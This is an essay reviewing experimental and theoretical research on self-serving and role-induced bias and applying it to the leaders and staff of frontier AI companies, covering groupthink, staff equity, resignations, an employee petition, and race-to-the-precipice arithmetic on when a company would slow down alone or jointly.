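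The gap of eight percentage points is modest, but it took only a sentence about an imaginary client to produce it. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

In a further experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four. In each group, one person was selling a fictional company, another was buying it, and each had an adviser. After reporting to their clients, the advisers privately told the experimenters what they truly thought the company was worth. They earned extra money if their estimate was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million, while the sellers' advisers gave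 an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

Advisers could only lose money by exaggerating to the experimenters, so these private figures were probably sincere. The advisers knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

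How advisers were paid made no clear difference to their private estimates. Even those on a fixed fee, who gained nothing if their client got a good price, were biased. But the experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment type.

The result still matters for the oversight of AI companies. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board have no financial stake in the company, which removes one source of bias. But if advisers become partisan simply by working for someone, these trustees could come to share the company's view of itself, although they don't have an adviser's duty to take its side.

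### Thinking worse of other people

A leader who says "better us than them" must also hold a view about their rivals. *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people think worse of others when this excuses selfishness. One player could take tokens from another, who could accept a corrupt side payment that left less for the two of them to share. Some of the first players could take many tokens and others only a few. Those who could take more did so, and they were also more likely to believe that the other player would accept the side payment, even though they knew no more about that player than those who could take only a few.

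The experiment changed what a player stood to gain without changing the evidence, which makes it one of the more direct tests of a motive. But a later paper, *On self-serving strategic beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2020), reports a conflicting result from a game in which a player could take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from doing harm later. A company that builds AI first because it fears what a rival would do reasons in a similar way. If players were making excuses, they should have expected worse of their opponents than neutral observers did, but the two groups' beliefs did not differ. The evidence that leaders would come to think badly of rivals because it suits them is therefore mixed, and some of their distrust may be accurate.

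### "If I don't, someone else will"

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money to let a mouse die. Some people decided alone about a single mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all of the group's eight mice died if at least one person took the money. People in groups took the money significantly more often.

Suppose a member of such a group thinks each of the other seven has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all seven refuse is then 1 in 128, so by refusing she would give up the money for a less than 1% chance of saving the mice. Falk and colleagues asked people how likely their own choice was to decide the outcome. Those in groups thought it less likely, and that belief largely explained why more of them accepted.

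Each of the eight people reasonably believed that she couldn't change the result, because the rules made that nearly true. The experiment therefore shows how much people will do once they believe this, rather than showing that they deceive themselves. Anyone who holds such a belief has good reason to examine it carefully. AI companies are also in a different position, because OpenAI and Google can see what Anthropic does and adjust, while the eight people chose once and couldn't respond to one another.

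The excuse that someone else would do it anyway doesn't always work. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, gave people the chance to do something selfish that another participant could do if they refused. Having a likely replacement made people more willing to do it only when there was no social norm that the act was immoral.

The AI industry plainly has no norm against racing to build superintelligence, since its most admired people are doing it, though people who think a company should never risk everyone's lives would say that such a norm already exists. Bartling and Özdemir's result suggests that if engineers and investors came to see the race as shameful, the excuse that rivals would carry on anyway would lose some of its power, even if those rivals were just as ready to do so. The result doesn't show how strong the norm would have to be to outweigh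 the chance of making a fortune.

### Seeing oneself as better and less biased

Most people think they are more moral than average. Some of this may be reasonable, because people know much more about their own good intentions than about a stranger's. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2017) tried to separate the reasonable part of this belief from the unreasonable part. They asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on traits related to morality, competence and sociability. Almost everyone rated their own morality higher than they could justify. This excess was larger than for the other traits and was not linked to self-esteem.

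On this evidence, five founders who each think their own company is the most principled are behaving like almost everyone else, though one of them may still be right.

People also see bias more easily in others than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that students rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, and airport travellers did the same when comparing themselves with other travellers. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves above average read a description of how the tendency to do so could have affected them, and most insisted that their ratings had been accurate. Altman's post about the "ring of power" fits this pattern, since his example of someone affected was Musk. Critics of the companies are just as likely to have this blind spot.

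Moral licensing is the related idea that doing something good makes people feel free to do something bad. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2017) hired well over a thousand workers for a real job and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. Those workers were about a fifth more likely to shirk. By analogy, staff who are proud of their company's safety research might worry less about a rushed launch.

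This analogy deserves little weight. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 comparisons and found only a small to medium average effect. In *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect became much smaller, and by one method it vanished. List and Momeni's workers also differ from a chief executive weighing her own record, because they were cheating an employer whose charity was not their own doing.

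### What reduced the bias

The most promising remedy is to make people write down what is wrong with their own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reran the motorcycle case in *Creating Convergence* with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their course grades. After reading the file, half of the students had to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. Only 4% of the pairs who did this failed to settle, against 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others, and their legal costs were half as high.

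In earlier work by the same researchers, merely telling people about the bias did not reduce it. People who were told expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Spamann reminded some of his law students, just before they predicted the outcome, that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. This reminder similarly had no detectable effect on the gap between the two sides' predictions.

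Rewards for accuracy have not done much to reduce self-serving bias either. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) had people prepare arguments for the prosecution or the defence in a criminal case and then predict the verdict. An offer of 100 euros for a correct prediction did not reduce their bias toward their assigned side, presumably because they were unaware of it.

Listing weaknesses has worked less well since 1997. Stark and Milyavsky tested it on 468 students from twelve American law schools, who acted as lawyers in an updated version of the case. It reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's award, including among students who strongly disliked ambiguity, the group that started with the most bias. But it did not reduce the bias in their judgements of what would be fair. Stark and Milyavsky had also removed a sentence from the original instructions because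 they thought it might suggest the desired answer, so some of the large improvement in 1997 may have come from students doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. They also report that other researchers tried the method on practising lawyers with real cases, without success. Those researchers suspected that bias is harder to reduce in lawyers who have more invested in the outcome.

Listing weaknesses might help an AI executive predict more accurately how often outside testers will break the company's safeguards. But "Are we the right people to build this?" is closer to a judgement of fairness, and the method failed for those judgements.

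Another method might suit the case for leading the race. Spamann describes a study by Mark Schweizer in which people estimated the separate parts of a probability calculation and then saw the answer their estimates implied. This eliminated the bias, though the participants were not lawyers and the question was not a legal one. An AI leader could do the same with the probabilities behind her case for competing, and might find that they don't support her conclusion. She could still skew each estimate slightly, but she would have to do so in view of her colleagues.

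The strongest protection against self-serving beliefs is to read the evidence before having a side. A company's founder already has one, but the company can ask other people to judge a safety plan before telling them whose it is.

### A wish, a role or different starting beliefs

Much of the research on motivated reasoning compares people who are already on opposing sides, such as Democrats and Republicans, rather than assigning them to sides. It finds that each group accepts evidence that suits it and criticizes the rest. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that the two groups differ in their prior beliefs as well as in what they want to be true. This is a newer form of the "cold" explanation that Kunda considered, in which prior beliefs produce the same results without any motive.

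Suppose an employee is 90% sure that her company is careful, while an outsider is only 50% sure. Both read a report that concludes the company is careless. They agree that such a report has an 80% chance of appearing if the company is careless and a 20% chance if it is careful. By Bayes' rule, the employee's confidence should fall from 90% to 69%, and the outsider's from 50% to 20%. She now thinks the report is probably wrong, while he thinks it is probably right. Both have reasoned correctly, even though she seems to an onlooker to be making excuses.

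This objection seriously weakens attempts to infer AI leaders' motives from how they respond to criticism. If Anthropic's leaders dismiss a hostile report that outsiders find convincing, they may be protecting their interests, or they may know something outsiders don't. Their initial 90% estimate might itself come from wishful thinking, but we can't tell that from their response to the report.

It is a much smaller problem for the experiments with random roles. Students were randomly assigned to speak for the government or the defendant, so both groups began with the same beliefs on average. The role must have caused the difference in their predictions.

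However, a role can bias people without making them want a particular conclusion to be true. Someone who has spent ten minutes arguing for the government can recall the government's arguments more easily, and may mistake that ease for a sign that the arguments are strong. Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" for this reason, and notes that the bias persists after people have given up the role and have nothing left to gain. Moore and colleagues similarly hesitate to call advisers who were paid fixed fees self-serving. The experiment in which people grew more confident when they could profit from persuading others is better evidence of a motive, because it varied the opportunity to profit.

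Most of these experiments therefore support the charge that AI leaders' position biases them, whether or not they care about the money. This is slightly different from the charge that they hold self-serving beliefs. It is milder but harder to answer, because a leader who gave away her shares could still be biased by running the company.

### How far the findings apply to AI leaders

An AI leader has billions of dollars at stake, while most of the participants in these experiments had a few dollars or part of a course grade. Larger stakes could strengthen or weaken self-serving beliefs, because they give people more reason to want a particular conclusion but also more reason to be accurate. The incentive to be accurate is weaker for an AI leader, who may never learn whether she was right.

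Some evidence comes from decisions about large sums. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, which compared the last offer each side turned down with the outcome in court. Plaintiffs did worse at trial than the offer they had refused in 61% of cases, by $43,100 on average. Defendants did worse in only 24% of cases, but by $1.14 million on average. Experienced lawyers did no better than new ones. These figures exaggerate the bias, though, because a case reaches trial only if the two sides can't agree on its value. Landeo explains that this can happen when both make honest, random errors. The cases that reach trial are therefore the ones where somebody was probably too hopeful, a selection effect like the one among AI founders.

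Most of the other experiments also used students, but the debaters and auditors were not novices, and economists have found overconfidence among chief executives. A more serious difference is that AI leaders chose their side. A debater assigned a position at random has no earlier opinion to defend, whereas a founder usually had reasons for starting her company, and they may be good ones. These experiments can't be used to separate the confidence that comes from those reasons from the confidence her role has added since. She has also held that role for years. Spamann's students were no more biased after five days than after 40 minutes, but no experiment has followed people for a decade while they hired hundreds of others who agree with them.

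The finding that holds up best against these doubts is that taking a side changes what people sincerely believe about the facts. Experiments have found this in several countries, among both students and experienced people, including when sides were assigned at random and when participants were paid for accuracy. It is also well established that people underestimate their own bias and that warning them about it does little. There is moderate evidence that listing weaknesses improves predictions. It is much less certain that people think worse of rivals when it suits them, or that doing good deeds makes people feel freer to do bad ones.

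None of these experiments tested people who build frontier AI, and nobody seems to have run one on the leaders of frontier AI companies. Starting with their staff would not be difficult. An experimenter could randomly assign employees of several companies to defend or criticise an invented company's safety plan, then pay them to predict the grade that independent reviewers gave it. That would show whether people who think about AI risk every day are less easily biased than law students. It wouldn't show what a founder believes about her own company, because experimenters can't randomly assign founders to companies.

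## How the belief is kept up inside a company

In the experiments on role bias, most participants held their role for minutes or days, usually alone. At an AI company, thousands of people hold the same role for years and see how their colleagues respond to bad news. That can sustain a belief that a person working alone would have dropped.

### When one person's denial encourages another's

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how this happens. Several people work on a joint project and receive the same news about whether it is a good one. Each person either accepts bad news or explains it away, and then decides whether to keep working. Until the results come, people enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and dread a bad one, so they benefit from a hopeful belief even if it leads them to do damage. Nobody in the model has private information, so nobody is copying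 a colleague who might know more.

Suppose Ana and Ben work together. If their project is sound, each person's work will eventually give each of them 5 points. If it is harmful, each person's work will eventually take 10 points from each of them. Working takes 1 point of effort, and waiting for a result feels 0.8 times as good or as bad as the result itself. They have just learned that the project is harmful. Ana can accept this and stop, or convince herself that the project is sound and carry on.

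If Ben accepts the news and stops, Ana does better to accept it too, which gives her 0 points. If she denies it, she expects that both of them will work and earn her 10 points, and looking forward to that is worth 8. But she loses 1 point to effort and later loses 10 through her own work, so she ends up with −3.

If Ben denies the news, Ana suffers much more by facing the facts. She stops, but she will still lose 10 points from Ben's work, and she loses another 8 from dreading it. If she joins him in denial, she gains 8 points from hope, loses 1 to effort and later loses 20.

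| | Ana faces the facts | Ana denies them |
|---|---|---|
| Ben faces the facts | 0 | −3 |
| Ben denies them | −18 | −13 |

Ana is now better off in denial, even though her denial doubles the damage the project does to her. Ben is in the same position, so they can both be realistic or both be in denial, and either state will last. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Ben's denial spreads to Ana only if his mistake hurts her. If his work on a harmful project did her no harm, she would score 0 for facing the facts and −3 for denying them, whatever he did. If his misplaced optimism helped her, as when a teammate keeps trying in a match they will probably lose, the bad news would be less bad and she would find it easier to accept. The spread of denial also depends on how much feelings count. If waiting for the outcome felt only half as good or bad as the outcome itself, Ana would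 face the facts even if Ben didn't.

An AI company resembles the harmful case because, if its work is making a catastrophe more likely, a researcher who realises this is still exposed to whatever her colleagues build. Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in ventures that use new and complex technology and usually make large profits but carry a small chance of disaster, and among people who have few ways out. A good AI researcher can easily find another job, but resigning won't protect her from a catastrophe.

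The threat of extinction can make people more prone to denial. In the model, a worse disaster makes a person's own mistakes more harmful to her, which favours realism, but it also makes her colleagues' mistakes more frightening to think about, which favours denial. The second effect tends to be stronger when her fate depends mostly on what other people do. This is the case in a company with thousands of employees, where one researcher's work barely changes the danger she faces.

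All this is theory, and Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated beliefs across a whole firm. He relied on inquiries into disasters such as NASA's two space shuttle accidents and the collapse of the energy company Enron. He also cites a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues. Mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell when prices fell, than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. Since they risked their own money, they probably believed what their industry was telling customers. But people who were already hopeful about house prices may have been more likely to choose to work in mortgages.

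### Confidence at the top

In the model, managers influence workers' beliefs more than workers influence theirs. Workers can lose their jobs if managers misjudge the future, while managers lose little if one worker is too hopeful. Workers therefore have a strong reason to deny bad news when their manager does, and they find it easier to face the facts when their manager is realistic. If this is right, the chief executive's confidence matters more than anyone else's.

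*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, measures such confidence among chief executives of large American firms by how long they hold their stock options. An option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. The executives can't sell their options, and their careers and savings already depend on the firm, so a cautious one should use an option and sell the shares once their price has risen well above the fixed one. The paper classes chief executives as overconfident if they held an option until its final year even though the shares stood at least 40% above the fixed price. The odds that these executives would buy another company in a given year were 65% higher than for the rest. When an overconfident executive announced a purchase, the buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.9%, against 0.12% for the others.

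A chief executive who buys a company usually thinks he can run it better than its present owners, which is a little like thinking that powerful AI would be safer in his own hands. But holding stock options is an imperfect measure of overconfidence. An executive may hold them because he knows something good about the firm, enjoys risk, wants to delay tax or hopes to impress investors. Malmendier and Tate checked for inside knowledge and found that the executives did not, on average, profit from waiting. The measure also compares chief executives with one another, so it can't show that they are overconfident as a group. And it measures confidence in a share price, not in one's fitness to handle a dangerous technology.

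Judging AI leaders' confidence by whether they keep their shares would be hard in any case. Sam Altman has no shares in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), and founders of unlisted companies have had few chances to sell. If an executive keeps his shares because he can't easily sell them, that isn't evidence of how confident he is.

### What the staff own

Altman's employees do own shares. OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, Fortune reports from figures in the Wall Street Journal. That was about 34 times what big technology companies typically paid before they went public, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The total came to 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. A few very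 large grants can raise an average, so most employees may have received much less.

Shares like these vest (become the employee's property) in stages, normally starting after a year. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI halved this wait in April 2025 and abolished it that December, so that new staff could take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any shares. xAI reportedly made a similar change. A shorter wait also means that a recruit with doubts loses less by leaving early, although every later stage still rewards staying.

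Employees who own stock in their company all have a reason to want its value to rise. A researcher who concludes that the company should slow down may also have to accept that her savings will shrink, and so may the colleagues she tries to persuade. Shared ownership also makes employees' finances depend more on one another's decisions, which makes denial more contagious in Bénabou's model. At Enron, company stock made up 58% of employees' pension savings on average. They could have moved the money at almost any point, but most never did.

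There is no comparable evidence that AI employees with more shares have more faith in their company, and one observation suggests the opposite. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" about extinction, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Senior employees probably own the most shares. Marks was giving an impression, not a survey result, but if he is right, wealth has not stopped people at Anthropic from believing in the danger. Wealth could still affect what they think the company should do about it.

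### Who joins and who leaves

A company can also become more certain of its mission without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose that 80 of its 100 employees are 70% sure that the company makes the world safer, and the other 20 are only 30% sure. The average is 62%. If the 20 doubters leave and the company replaces them with people who applied because they are 80% sure, the average rises to 72%. A newcomer who takes her colleagues' confidence as evidence will give it too much weight, because the doubters have left and some of her colleagues, like her, joined because they were already confident.

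Many organisations attract employees who already share their managers' vision. Bénabou cites work by the economist Eric Van den Steen in which this happens when managers have a strong vision. One advantage is that people who agree on the goal are easier to coordinate.

An outside AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects says that people at the frontier companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy", and that living in such surroundings will distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. He thinks the distortion makes them exaggerate how fast AI will improve itself, and therefore the danger. Many of them bet on AI before almost anyone else and have been right repeatedly, but he says this record doesn't make their next forecast right. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses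 that staff carry on despite their fears because they share an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

Both are outsiders describing a culture they dislike, but they raise a possibility that denial doesn't cover. If staff overestimate how powerful AI will soon be and how much depends on who builds it, they will be more afraid than they should be and more convinced that their own company has to be among those building it, and the fear and the flattering belief in their own importance can reinforce each other.

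People who lose faith in one company often move to another. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He now works at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon made the same move in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its work on safety, according to Queally (2026). These moves removed two critics from OpenAI and brought Anthropic two people who already thought it was the better company.

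Others leave the companies, sometimes at financial risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI wanted departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, though he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, and he kept the shares, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused.

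Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about such agreements, six of them anonymously. The Hill quotes their complaint that confidentiality terms prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The employees asked the companies to stop banning criticism related to risk. In Bénabou's model, companies have a reason to agree to this early. Once people have committed themselves to a project, they would rather not hear bad news about it, and may all want to silence whoever brings it. If an organisation promises to protect critics before there is anything to criticise, denial becomes less attractive, because the bad news will probably come out anyway.

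Coxon gave up less than Kokotajlo stood to lose, as far as anyone knows. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that a company under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners.

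Coxon describes how ordinary staff at Anthropic hear the "better us than them" argument. In the posts that Queally reproduces, he wrote that people there understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think nobody else will act responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes at all. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. Low opinions of rivals are easy to keep up when few people in a company work with them, but Coxon had worked at OpenAI for most of three years and thought neither company was acting responsibly.

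As he was leaving, he also wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed "should require extraordinary confidence that no better trajectories exist". This challenges the claim that a company's victory would be better than any available alternative, including a slowdown.

### Dissent from those who stay

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think their organisation is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Umoh, who applies the idea to Coxon, notes that people who stay have access and influence, while those who leave can speak freely. Umoh adds that the longer people take part in something they later condemn, the harder it is to tell whether they are acting on principle or seeking absolution. Hirschman also worried that exit and voice can work against each other, because if the people who care most leave first, those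 who remain complain less.

In Coxon's case the opposite happened, at least for a while. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, publicly agreed that staff really do think AI could kill everyone, and wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Queally, he added that he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about AI improving itself until it became superintelligent. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way of aligning AI, only methods that can "nudge" it towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reports.

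People in the grip of complete groupthink don't write such things under their own names about their employer. Anthropic's staff may be denying something, but they aren't denying that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents him and Coxon as having heard the same argument for carrying on, which only Hubinger found good enough to keep working there. So they almost entirely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to help build the technology.

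The largest act of voice so far came six weeks earlier, on July 28, 2026, when employees of frontier companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the short text in full. The signatories say that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They add that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down don't exist. They ask the US government to back an international project to create these "technical and governance tools".

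The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, to 1,324 in the copy that Willison (2026) described a few days later. They included Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A count from the first evening, which Mowshowitz quotes, compares the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

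| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

A low share doesn't mean the rest disagreed, because the employee totals include people who do no research and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Anthropic's higher share fits Coxon's remark that its people understand the stakes better than OpenAI's, although it may also reflect who collected the signatures.

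The petition is a weak test of whether staff can disagree with their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. An Anthropic employee who signed was therefore agreeing with her chief executive. The signatories also did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who believes her company should stay at the front until everyone slows down together could agree with the whole petition.

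Some signatories went further in their own statements. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, and Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, called the race "deadly". Neither suggested that OpenAI should stop while its rivals continued, and Gao assumed that no single company would. Staff at these companies evidently feel free to say that the race is dangerous and that everyone should slow down. Current staff have offered much less open criticism of the claim that their own company should be in the race. Many may have examined that claim and found it sound, but the people most likely to reject it are also the most likely to have left or never applied.

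## How the belief changes the incentive to slow down

Many people at frontier companies want everyone to slow down but don't want their own company to go first. These positions can be consistent. If a rival's victory would be more dangerous than their own company's, slowing down alone could make a catastrophe more likely, even though slowing down together would make it less likely. Some arithmetic shows how much safer a leader must think their own company is before that belief changes their decision, and when it also gets in the way of an agreement.

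### How bad a rival's victory seems

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to build AI. Several teams compete to build the first powerful system. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster equally bad for every team.

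In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders came close to an enmity of 1 when they worried about an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, because they feared what he would do with an AI that worked.

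Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s. One team considers lowering its level by a tiny amount, ε. That raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the highest capability a team can have. (When μ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners.) Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because either side's AI would work with probability s. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI has become more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

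s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 1 and 33% at 0.75. At 0.5 or below, the teams take every precaution. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1 and still 60% at 0.5. Enmity has to fall to 0.2 before the teams are completely safe.

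Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

In the model, when all capabilities are public, the strongest team cuts precautions just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, which is how much the teams fear one another's success. With a lead of 0.3, it takes 30% of full precautions at an enmity of 1 and 60% at an enmity of 0.5. This partly supports companies that say they need a lead in order to be careful, because a bigger lead increases safety in the model, though by less when enmity is higher.

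The model treats all the teams as equally responsible. Their safety levels can differ when their capabilities do, but no team believes it is naturally more careful than the others. AI leaders usually do believe, rightly or wrongly, that their own companies are more careful, so their choice needs a different calculation.

### When a leader would slow down alone

Suppose two companies have equal chances of winning a race, and the head of one cares only about avoiding a catastrophe, not about profit or who has power afterwards. If she thinks a win by either company carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, then by her estimate racing gives the world an 80% chance of avoiding one.

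Suppose that if her company slows down alone, every risk falls by four percentage points, because her engineers would have more time for testing and her rival would feel less hurried. Her company's chance of winning would also fall, from 50% to 20%, but losing doesn't matter to her because she thinks both companies are equally dangerous. Slowing down scores 0.84, so she slows down.

Another leader thinks that her own company's victory carries a 5% risk and her rival's carries 35%. Racing still scores 0.80:

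0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80

If she slows down alone, the risks fall to 1% and 31%, but her rival will probably win:

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.75

So she races, though she is just as worried about catastrophe as the leader who slowed down, and no more selfish. If she is right about the two companies, racing is the right decision whenever her only alternative is to slow down alone. But her rival may believe the opposite about the two companies, and they can't both be right. If the true risk is 20% for each company, both leaders have refused to slow down when doing so would have made the world safer.

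With these figures, a leader's decision changes when she thinks her rival is about twice as dangerous as her own company, with risks of 26.7% and 13.3%. Near that threshold, a little wishful thinking can change her decision. Suppose the evidence supports risks of 15% for her company and 25% for her rival. Slowing down alone would score 0.81, and she should do it. If wishful thinking shifts her estimates to 12% and 28%, slowing down scores 0.79 and she races. No outsider could detect an error of three percentage points in estimates this uncertain. The same error would make no difference if her estimates were far from the threshold.

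Other motives can produce the same decision. Suppose she thinks both companies carry a 20% risk, but also dislikes the idea of her rival having a successful AI. An enmity of about 0.15 is enough to make her race. Or suppose she would receive a private reward if her company won without a catastrophe. She races if that reward is worth more to her than about 17% of the value she places on avoiding a catastrophe. A company's refusal to slow down is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of its motive, which could be an honest belief in its own safety, a fear of its rival's power or a wish for money.

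### When two companies would refuse to slow down together

A coordinated slowdown changes the calculation. Suppose that both companies slow down, every risk falls by the same four points, and each still has an even chance of winning. The leader who thinks both companies are equally dangerous gives this a score of 0.84. So does the leader who thinks her own company is much safer:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.84

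Both should prefer a fair joint slowdown to a race, which scores 0.80. Believing that one's own company is safer is a reason to refuse a unilateral slowdown, but it doesn't by itself justify refusing a fair joint one. The same is true of the private reward, as long as the slowdown doesn't reduce the company's chance of winning it or delay it so long that it loses much of its value.

The joint slowdown fails if each leader is also too confident of winning. Suppose both think their own victory carries a 5% risk and their rival's carries 35%, and each gives her own company a 70% chance of winning the race. Then racing scores

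0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86

which is better than 0.84, so both refuse. Any leader with these views who thought her chance of winning was above about 63% would do the same. Confidence alone wouldn't block the agreement, because a leader who thought both companies equally dangerous would still score the race at 0.80, however sure she was of winning it. It takes both beliefs together.

Whether a confident leader accepts a joint slowdown also depends on its terms. If everyone agreed to stop at the same level of capability, companies that were behind could catch up, and she would feel that she was giving up her advantage. If the agreement kept the companies in their present order, she might expect to keep her 70% chance, in which case she would score the joint slowdown at 0.90 and accept. The leaders of both companies might sign such an agreement while each believed their own company was ahead.

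Their estimates add up to 140%, so at least one must be too high. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, and it is a common explanation of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates it with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives the winner the full $100. If both think the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gave them more. If each is certain it will win, war seems worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. If each is 70% confident, war seems worth $50 to both, so only an even split could keep the peace.

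Fearon doesn't think optimism is a complete explanation. Fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree because each side has secrets, each should suspect that the other's secrets explain its confidence. Both could gain by comparing what they know, but he argues that they don't because each has reasons to bluff or hide its strengths. He adds in the article's abstract that rational states may also fail to make peace because they can't credibly promise to keep a bargain.

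Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had a far better intelligence service, so it knew more about Russia's forces than Russia knew about Japan's. Russian leaders didn't want a war in Asia, but they refused to make real concessions because they thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack.

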